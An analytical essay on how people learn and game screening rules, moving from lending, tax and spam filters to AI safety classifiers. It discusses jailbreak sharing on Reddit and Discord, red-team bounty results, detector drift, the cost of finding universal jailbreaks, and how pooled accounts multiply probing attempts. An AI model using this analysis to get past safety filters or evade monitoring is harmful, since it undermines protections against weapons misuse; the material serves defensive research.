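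Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can game a rule only in a fairly narrow set of cases, even if they know everything about it. People must be able to change the features the rule uses, and they must be able to do so without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Real cases support both sides. Colombian officials exploited the poverty formula once they had it, but American wage earners couldn't exploit the public tax-credit schedule in the same way because their employers reported their pay.

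Cofone and Strandburg also argue that operators tend to keep more secret than is good for society. The lender with a cutoff of 75 shows why. For every hundred applicants, it accepts five who will default if it publishes the cutoff, and refuses five who would have repaid if it keeps the cutoff secret. Suppose a default costs the lender $5,000 and a good loan earns it $500. Secrecy saves it $22,500 per hundred applicants, though its error rate is the same either way. The lender has no reason to count the harm to the five people it refuses, who may never find out that they were good enough.

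### Which assumptions matter most

Secrecy does more harm when qualified people have to change something to pass. It did so much damage in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations because good borrowers had to raise their scores and often missed the cutoff. An honest taxpayer doesn't need to do anything special to get past most fraud filters, so hiding those filters harms her much less. She may still suffer if a filter stops her return by mistake and she can't find out why, or if she believes a false rumour and changes a return that would have passed.

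Whether secrecy works also depends on how quickly people pool results relative to how long the rule stays in use. A hidden rule can outperform a public one as long as people guess badly, as they did in Kenya. But an operator who designs a rule assuming nobody knows it, then leaves it in place for years, may end up with the $4.64 error instead of the $3.78 one. A rule designed as if it were public loses little accuracy by comparison. When nobody had a reason to manipulate their phone use, the robust rule's error was only 8 cents larger than the standard rule's.

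The case for disclosure is stronger if people respond to a rule by improving. *Strategic Classification*, Ghalme and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues all judge people by their original features, so they count a borrower who pays off her debts to meet a published standard as a bad risk approved by mistake. If she has actually become a safer borrower, these models understate the benefits of telling her what the lender wants.

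Finally, all of these results concern average error rates. A secret rule that confuses nearly everyone will have a low average error rate, but it won't stop the one person patient enough to work it out. How much that matters depends on how much harm one person can do before the operator notices.

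## How a screener loses accuracy and what updating changes

Suppose a lender finds that people with credit cards are more likely to repay loans. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have a card and 90 percent of them would repay, compared with 70 percent of the 500 without one. The lender starts lending only to cardholders. Applicants learn the rule, and 200 of the people without cards open one just to qualify. If they are no more likely to repay than before, 84 percent of the 700 cardholders will now repay. The gap between people with and without cards has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14, so the lender now learns less from whether an applicant has a card.

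When the lender retrains its rule, it has repayment records only for the people it lent to. It can see that cardholders have become riskier, but it has no new figure for people without cards, because it refused them all. It therefore can't tell whether cards no longer predict repayment or a recession has made everyone less likely to repay. The rule it chooses will again change how people behave next year.

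### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this cycle. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or data it is about. Write θ for the screener's rule, D(θ) for the cases that turn up once that rule is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how wrong the rule is about a case Z. A rule θ* is a stable point if

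θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

θ* is the best rule for the cases that arise when θ* is in use, so an operator who retrains on those cases will get θ* again.

Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. In the earlier lender example, borrowers' scores before any gaming are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and borrowers repay only if that score is above 60. After each round the lender finds out who would have repaid, including among the people it refused, and picks the cutoff that would have been right for that round.

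If a stricter cutoff makes people try harder, the lender's cutoff may settle at one value. Suppose everyone adds to their score half the amount by which the cutoff exceeds 40. With a cutoff of 60 they add 10 points, so the lender moves it to 70. They then add 15, so the lender moves it to 75, then to 77.5, and gradually towards 80. At 80 everyone adds 20 points, which makes 80 the right cutoff.

But a stricter cutoff may also make people give up. Suppose everyone adds 20 points to their score if the cutoff is 70 or lower, and nothing if it is higher. When the cutoff is 60, applicants add 20 points, so the lender raises it to 80. Then nobody adds points, so the lender lowers it back to 60, and the cycle repeats forever. The lender misjudges 20 percent of applicants in every round. At 60 it accepts bad risks whose original scores are between 40 and 60, and at 80 it refuses good ones between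 60 and 80. Yet each new cutoff would have made no mistakes on the data the lender used to choose it. If the lender had stayed at 70 and never retrained, it would have misjudged only 10 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. Under this condition, each retraining reduces the rule's distance from the stable point by at least a fixed proportion, just as the lender halved its distance from 80 each time. The swinging lender violates the condition because a tiny change in the cutoff around 70 makes everyone change their behaviour at once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss isn't curved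 and smooth enough or the population reacts too strongly.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records. Borrowers could change three of their ten features: how much of their available credit they used, and how many property loans and open credit lines they had. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change.

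A stable rule isn't necessarily accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show that any stable rule is close to the best possible one if people respond only weakly to it. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining is guaranteed to settle on the rule with the highest error. An operator could easily mistake this for success, since no other rule would look better on the operator's data.

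In some cases, like the swinging lender's, no single rule is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a stable mixture of rules still always exists, however people respond. The lender could use a cutoff of 70 half the time and one just above 70 the other half. It would misjudge roughly 10 percent of applicants, and no single cutoff would have done better on the combined data.

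### Who moves first

These examples assume that people finish reacting to one rule before the operator introduces the next. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the two sides adapt at different speeds. If a spam filter stays unchanged for months, spammers will write messages that get past it. If the operator instead retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their messages only once a week, each new message will spend most of the week facing filters that have already adjusted to it. The spammer's best choice is then the message that does best after the filter has reacted, even if a different message would do better against today's filter.

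The side that updates more slowly therefore moves first in effect, and the faster side responds. The European bank whose loan officers could retry an application within minutes moved first, because its rating formula stayed the same while the officers experimented. Zrnic and colleagues describe the reverse in ride-sharing, where drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then come back.

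Zrnic and colleagues found that both the operator and the population can be better off when the operator reacts quickly. In one of their models, a lender predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift those features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcomes. If everyone shifts by m units, a lender that retrains quickly will reduce the weight it puts on the features to 1/(1 + m²) of what it was. People's predicted outcomes then rise by m/(1 + m²), which is 0.5 for a shift of 1 but only 0.4 for a shift of 2, so people who foresee the retraining will shift by only 1 unit.

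If the lender instead sets a rule and never changes it, people have no reason to hold back and will shift by the full 2 units. The lender expects this and sets a low weight from the start, so people still gain only 0.4. Gaming contributes 0.4 to the lender's error here, compared with 0.25 when the lender reacts quickly.

But this restraint depends on people acting together. The model treats the population as a single player, whereas one borrower among thousands can't affect how the lender retrains, so she does best by shifting as far as she can. The result therefore fits a spammer who sends millions of messages, or drivers who coordinate, better than it fits borrowers who have never met. The theory also assumes one side is much faster than the other.

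### A mortgage model whose inputs changed meaning

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how large the errors can become, although the people who adapted were mainly lenders. They increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice known as securitisation. They securitised about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006.

Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn by asking questions, such as that the borrower was likely to lose his job. A lender that plans to sell a loan has much less reason to ask than one that plans to keep it. In 1997, lenders often looked into the circumstances of a borrower with a score of 600 before approving a mortgage. By 2006, they were more likely to check only the score.

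In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within about two years. The model predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. The table shows how far the predictions fell short for the next two years, in percentage points, and how much updating helped.

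| Year of loan | Model fitted once | Model refitted every year | Refitted, with later house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model every year removed only about 40 percent of the error, because the new data always described how lenders had behaved in earlier years. Falling house prices explain much of the rest. But in the last column, the model was given the change in house prices after the loan was made, which nobody knew at the time, and it still predicted too few defaults.

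Several checks suggest that lenders' behaviour mattered. When Rajan and colleagues used the same method to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was close to zero for borrowers who provided little documentation. From 2003, the errors were larger for these borrowers than for those with full paperwork, as one would expect if lenders had stopped asking questions. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version, says lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other information suggested the borrower was a worse risk.

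Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores. If they did this just to get a mortgage, their scores should have dropped soon afterwards. Rajan and colleagues found that such drops were more common among people with high scores, but the model's errors were worst for people with low scores. So gaming by borrowers doesn't explain the pattern well.

Lenders' incentives can't be the whole explanation either. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016. The models also did badly on loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think the models failed because the link between a borrower's recorded characteristics and what happens to her later, such as a fall in her house's value, changes over time. Training on loans from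 both good and bad years generally made simple statistical models more stable but did little for random forests, a machine-learning method. A screener can therefore lose a good deal of accuracy even if nobody adapts to it.

### Which spam techniques survived

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied what happens to spammers' techniques over time. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter that runs hundreds of tests on each message, each for a particular feature of spam. They tracked how often each test found a match in an archive averaging about 39,000 spam messages a month. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study with 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. The table counts SpamAssassin's tests.

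| What happened to the feature | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| It died out or nearly did | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| It survived to the end of the study | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| It fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half of the features died out in both studies, but filters may not have caused all of these extinctions. A feature can also disappear because spammers switch to different mailing software. Pu and Webb didn't publish their exact method for sorting the features, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which counts a feature as extinct even if it was hardly ever present. Some of the "extinct" techniques may therefore never have been popular.

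The techniques that spammers kept using are more surprising, because a free filter could already recognise them. Irwin and Friedman's example is a type of image in spam that promotes stocks. Spammers may not have known which features the filter detected, or may have been making enough money from people with poor filters. Dropping one feature might not have helped much, since the average message in Irwin and Friedman's collection matched about nine tests.

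The filter changed too. Of the 795 tests in one series of SpamAssassin versions, only 383 remained in the next. SpamAssassin stayed in use for years, but much of what a spammer had learned about its rules would soon have been out of date.

### Making attackers search for longer

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described in 2011 how Facebook fought spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. The system checked 25 billion actions a day. The three Facebook engineers divide the contest into four phases:

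- **Attack:** the attacker's messages are getting through and Facebook hasn't noticed.
- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response is working and the attacker hasn't noticed.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

Once the attacker finds a way around the response, the cycle starts again. Stein and colleagues argue that defenders should shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen the other two, until attacking is no longer worthwhile. Suppose an attacker's messages get through for eight hours before Facebook blocks them, and the attacker then takes two hours to notice the block and find a way around it. The messages get through 80 percent of the time. If noticing and searching take 32 hours instead, the messages get through only 20 percent of the time, even though Facebook detects them no faster.

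Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response. Someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victims couldn't. To lengthen the Mutate phase, Facebook relied on features that were hard for phishers to change. When it filtered messages by their wording, phishers altered the text. When it also looked at the internet addresses the messages came from, phishers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers. An ordinary classifier uses whichever features predict best, but Stein and colleagues would accept a weaker predictor if attackers found it harder to change.

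They also put speed ahead of accuracy, preferring a false positive rate of 2 percent today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to 1 percent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. A delay also gives the attack time to change, which makes the data used to improve the classifier less relevant.

Facebook partly solved the problem of the lender who never learns about the people it refuses. For a small group of users, its system recorded what it would have done but took no action. If it would have blocked a friend request, for example, the request went through and engineers could see whether the recipient rejected it. This showed how often the classifier was wrong, but it also let some abuse through.

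Hiding the response can harm honest users. Someone whom Facebook wrongly suspects of phishing may keep writing to friends who never receive the messages, as with the shadow bans that creators complain about. The strategy is sensible, but Stein and colleagues don't report how often this happened or measure how much longer attackers had to search because of it. *Deep Entity Classification*, which describes a later system for finding abusive accounts, also calls for features that attackers can't easily manipulate, so manipulation was evidently still a problem.

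### Why spam filters still work

Email filters have faced determined opponents for decades, and they are still useful enough that few people would want to use email without one. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. These are the company's own figures, and they imply that up to about 15 million unwanted messages still got through each day.

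One reason is that operators find out about their mistakes quickly. When a filter misses a spam message, the recipient can report it, and when it catches a legitimate one, the recipient may find it in the spam folder and move it back. A lender, by contrast, may wait years for a default and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The IRS often can't tell whether the returns it has stopped are fraudulent. Spammers can try to corrupt users' reports with fake accounts, so Facebook limited how many reports each account could make and gave more weight to people with a good record.

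Operators can also act on these reports quickly. By 2007, engineers could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. In Zrnic and colleagues' terms, a spammer who takes a week to design a new campaign has to move first.

Spammers can disguise the text of a message, but the message still has to get the reader to do something, such as visit a website or buy a stock. Filters can look for the website's address, which costs more to replace than a few words. Blocklists picked up the addresses advertised by the Storm botnet, a large network of hijacked computers, after only 18 minutes on average.

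Operators have also made it harder for spammers to start again under a new name. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove which domain the messages come from and to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3 percent. A sender who breaks the rules damages the whole domain's reputation, so each failed attempt makes the next less likely to succeed.

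Finally, most spam makes money only in bulk. If one message in a million leads to a sale, a spammer who gets a thousand messages through before the filter adapts will probably earn nothing. The filter can therefore miss those thousand messages and still make spamming unprofitable. But if a criminal writes a single convincing email to a company's accountant, the filter has to catch it the first time, because the criminal needs to get through only once.

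## How users learn AI safety filters

An AI company's safety filter screens a huge volume of requests, as a spam filter does, but the company can't ignore a few misses, because one good set of instructions for a weapon could lead to serious harm. Users can also experiment with a safety filter far more easily than borrowers can with a lender. But few users want anything dangerous, and the company can check the model's answers as well as the users' requests.

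### What a filter checks and what the user sees

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate filter is meant to catch cases where the model would answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, designed to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first checks the user's request before the model responds. The second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

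Anthropic trains both filters on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules in ordinary English. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining the filters.

A user whose attempt fails sees a refusal or an answer that breaks off, so she learns within seconds that it failed, but not necessarily why. The model may have declined or a filter may have blocked the attempt, and she may be no better at telling these apart than TikTok users are at telling moderation from recommendation. Success is also harder for her to recognize than for a borrower who gets a loan, because an answer that gets through may be vague or wrong.

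Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, reusable methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden requests in some field. A single lucky answer wouldn't do much to help an amateur trying to make a weapon, because he would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

### How the filter compares with other screeners

A tax filer gets about one trial a year. The European loan officer who ran 69 trials on one application was exceptional even among people who could retry within minutes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people testing one of Anthropic's newer filters made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. Each attempt takes little effort, and a user who loses an account can usually open another, which a borrower can't do with a credit file.

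A working bypass is also easy to share because it is usually just text. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that people with little skill can reuse one bypass, unchanged, for many requests. The AI company may not hear about the bypass, because someone who has obtained forbidden instructions has no reason to report the failure, unlike someone who finds spam in their inbox.

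Several other differences favour the company, the first being that dangerous requests are rare. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 requests to a public chatbot in 2023, or one in 365. The researchers checked only requests that had produced a toxic answer, so they may have missed some. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its newest filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. The filter would have refused one request in 2,000, and some of those users presumably meant no harm.

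A service with millions of users may therefore have only a small group testing its filter on weapons. Many more people look for ways around the rules on explicit fiction, but what they find may not help the smaller group much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said it took 5 hours to get a model to help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

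An answer also has to be useful, and getting past the filter can make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49 percent with one jailbreak and 32 percent with another. Lowd and Meek's spammer faced the same trade-off. But one jailbreak did less damage than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues think attackers could probably develop ones that do less still.

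The company also gets a second chance to catch a dangerous exchange, because a safety filter can judge the model's answer, which the user can influence only through the model. A lender judges only what the borrower submits. Anthropic's newer filter reads each answer together with the request that led to it. A check that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier that uses more.

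Finally, a company can replace a filter much faster than Colombia could replace its poverty questionnaire. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers. Both were back less than three weeks later. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". Developers of open-weight models can't replace a filter this way, because they can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

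### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

There is good evidence that users pooled what they knew during ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public data sets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

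Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79 percent did so only once. But 28 accounts shared an average of nine jailbreaks each over more than 100 days. The busiest account refined and shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. As with the tax preparers and the agents who filed pandemic loans, a few persistent people seem to have done a large part of the work.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Shen and colleagues sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these groups typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread the prompts that worked and dropped the others. This is plausible, but people may also copy a prompt because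 it is famous, whether or not it works, as they do with TikTok's "For You" hashtags.

One group of prompts started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. People on Discord had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, so the delay may have been intentional.

Someone who shares a jailbreak makes it more likely that the AI company will find and block it, whereas a parent who tells her neighbours about a tax credit loses nothing. The people with the most effective jailbreaks therefore have the most reason to keep them secret, so public collections are likely to contain the best-known jailbreaks but not necessarily the most effective ones.

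They also contain many prompts that are labelled as jailbreaks but don't really qualify. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 prompts with that label in the same collection and found that only about a third were universal. Many of the others were long role-plays meant to produce explicit stories.

OpenAI was slow to stop some of the prompts that worked. One, which succeeded on about 95 percent of forbidden questions, had been online for more than 240 days. But after a November 2023 update to ChatGPT, about 71 percent of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

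These jailbreaks date from a time when separate filters were weak, so they mainly had to overcome the model's own training. The three filters that Shen and colleagues tried lowered the jailbreaks' success rate by only 2 to 9 percentage points. The study therefore shows how a population shares what it finds, but not how quickly it could learn a modern filter.

### A detector that retrains on its own labels

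Piet and colleagues studied what happens to a fixed filter as jailbreaks change. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week the current detector classified the new requests, and the next version learned from those classifications as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the unchanged detector missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period. The retrained one missed 0.3 percent, and retraining on correct labels did no better.

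This kind of self-training works as long as jailbreaks change slowly. If this week's jailbreaks differ only a little from last week's, the detector will recognise nearly all of them, and training on them will prepare it for next week's. But it needs enough labelled data to start with. When Piet and colleagues gave a detector only a week of labelled data and retrained it monthly, it did hardly better than one they never retrained.

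The detector did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automated attack that were not in the training data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other. The researchers also built a second system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt can also produce other forbidden answers. This system caught 51 and 79 percent of the same two kinds, but it did worse than the retrained detector on the jailbreaks from 2023.

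The change was slow partly because of how the data was built. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated uses of 76 prompts from a website where people voted for the ones that worked. Each day the simulation picked ten prompts, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes quickly. Real users may switch prompts more abruptly.

The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The rise from 0.2 to 5.5 percent is therefore drift, meaning that the detector became less accurate as a side effect of people changing their prompts to get past the models.

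If users were trying to beat the detector, they would keep using the prompts it missed. The detector would label those prompts harmless, and retraining on those labels would teach it to keep letting them through. This is the opposite of the lender's problem, because the detector is never corrected on the cases it wrongly accepted. Weekly retraining takes few resources and remedies drift, but the 0.3 percent figure doesn't measure how well it would work against users who try to evade the detector.

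### Paid attacks on Anthropic's filters

Most of the evidence on newer filters comes from red-teaming, in which a developer invites people to attack its system and report what they find. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and probably closer to 4,700.

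Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a fault in the surrounding software, not in the classifier.

The filter in this test refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built one that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. With it, the system refused more than 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without it. But the second test was automated, with no people trying to find the new filter's weaknesses.

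Later testing was less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues report the flaws that red-teamers found when they tested four successive designs with eight questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of the questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
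|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| The same in two stages, to reduce costs | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1, found after 30 hours | None |

The estimate that the final version is nearly four times as strong as the previous generation is weakly supported because it rests on one high-risk flaw. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such flaws on average, but testers would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Similarly, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours doesn't rule out a true rate of one every 580 hours.

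Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

Safeguards vary widely between companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for FAR.AI in the week of 13 July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining mostly public techniques, and another 500 with guidance from experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the forbidden requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

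| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. About 6 percent of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77 percent of expert-guided ones.

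A user blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model, much as people seem to have sought out lenders with weak checks during the pandemic. Users who can find out which filters are weak don't have to learn a strong filter's decision boundary.

The test left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are the ones that involve learning. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of public prompts because they expected exact copies to do poorly, since companies patch the ones that circulate widely. A zero in the table therefore means only that a particular set of fixed attacks failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

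The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by the time needed to break them, instead of in money. Davies said that for some models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute still broke every system it tested. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and Davies credited the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. Davies gave the talk soon after the institute had worked on GPT-5, so these figures are older than FAR.AI's.

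Seven hours of work would put off most people. But if one person does it and a thousand others copy the result, the work averages 25 seconds per user.

Anthropic's models did well in FAR.AI's comparison, but the company later decided that its filters weren't good enough for the models it planned to release next. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In a separate decision, the company also delayed training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

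The quoted passage doesn't mention users getting past the filters, so the pause isn't evidence that a population had learned them. A filter can become inadequate without getting less accurate, because the same false negative rate will lead to more harm if a new model can give much more dangerous answers.

### How well testers stand in for users

Paid red-teaming is a reasonable way to measure how hard it is for a skilled person to break a filter for the first time. It also allows fair comparisons between filters, as long as the questions and grading stay the same. It is a much weaker guide to what a real population will do over several years.

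In some ways the testers are harder to defend against than the public. They have a prize to win and presumably don't risk losing their accounts. Few ordinary users would try 114 times an hour to get information about weapons, and those who did would be easy to notice.

But a population has far more time. If 28 people, the number of persistent accounts in Shen and colleagues' data, each spent ten hours a week on a filter, together they would pass the 1,736 hours of Anthropic's test in just over six weeks. If the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, they would find about 25 in a year, assuming the filter doesn't change.

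Testers competing for a prize also have a reason to keep partial discoveries to themselves, so a bounty may show little of what people can achieve by sharing them. In an open forum, people can combine their partial successes. The private Discord groups of 2023 fall in between, since their members shared prompts with each other but tried to keep them from spreading.

A company also can't be sure that it has invited the right people to test its safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The technique that led to the government's order wasn't known to be universal either, and Anthropic says the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. The red-teaming result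 may therefore have been right, but it didn't indicate that a narrower bypass would take the model off the market. In the same statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

However good a classifier is, it can't screen traffic that never passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Thousands of hours of attacks on a classifier won't reveal this kind of gap.

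Real traffic can also contain misuse that nobody thought to test for. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that these assessments revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed, and that they helped improve the other classifiers.

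How long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it takes to find. Suppose the same 28 people work a combined 40 hours a day and start searching again each time the company blocks the jailbreak they found. The table shows what share of the time they would have a working universal jailbreak.

| Work needed to find one | Company takes three weeks to block it | Company takes one day |
|---|---|---|
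| 100 hours | 89% | 29% |
| 1,736 hours | 33% | 2% |

The filter that takes 100 hours to break does slightly better when the company responds in one day than the much stronger filter does when the company takes three weeks. The table assumes that every search is equally hard, but people who understand why the last jailbreak worked may find the next one sooner. Red-teaming can measure the hours in the first column but not the company's delay, because testers are paid to report what they find.

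## Detecting and slowing coordinated learning

A company that suspects people are learning the rules of its safety filter can allow them fewer attempts, make each attempt less useful, or replace the filter before they can exploit what they know. Most of these measures also affect people who have never tried to get past a filter.

### How many trials an account provides

Suppose the company closes an account with probability b each time the filter blocks one of its requests. An account then provides 1/b blocked trials on average, counting the one that ends it, and M accounts whose owners pool their results provide M/b. If b is 0.2 and there are 1,000 accounts, each provides an average of five blocked trials, and together they average 5,000.

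Linking accounts can reduce the total number of blocked trials far more than stricter bans can. Raising b to 0.4 only halves the total, to 2,500. But if the company can sort the 1,000 accounts into 20 groups of 50 and closes a whole group whenever it would have closed one member, each group provides only five blocked trials, and the total falls to 100.

Replacing the filter makes old trials less useful. If the accounts produce 250 blocked trials a day and the company changes the filter every four days, people can collect at most 1,000 blocked trials against any one version. How much this helps depends on how different each new version is from the last.

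Honest users can lose their accounts too. If a user makes ten requests a day, the filter wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of them, and each block leads to a ban with probability b = 0.2, she has a 7 percent chance of losing her account within a year. A service with a million such users would wrongly ban about 70,000 of them. If the company instead waited for three blocked requests in the same week, her chance would fall to about three in a million, provided the errors were independent. But a virologist whose ordinary questions resemble forbidden ones might reach three blocks in an afternoon, and people testing the filter could stay below the limit by spacing out their attempts.

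The number of accounts isn't fixed either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. People looking for jailbreaks could use the same kind of network. One service that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. At b = 0.2, that many accounts would provide 100,000 blocked trials even without replacements.

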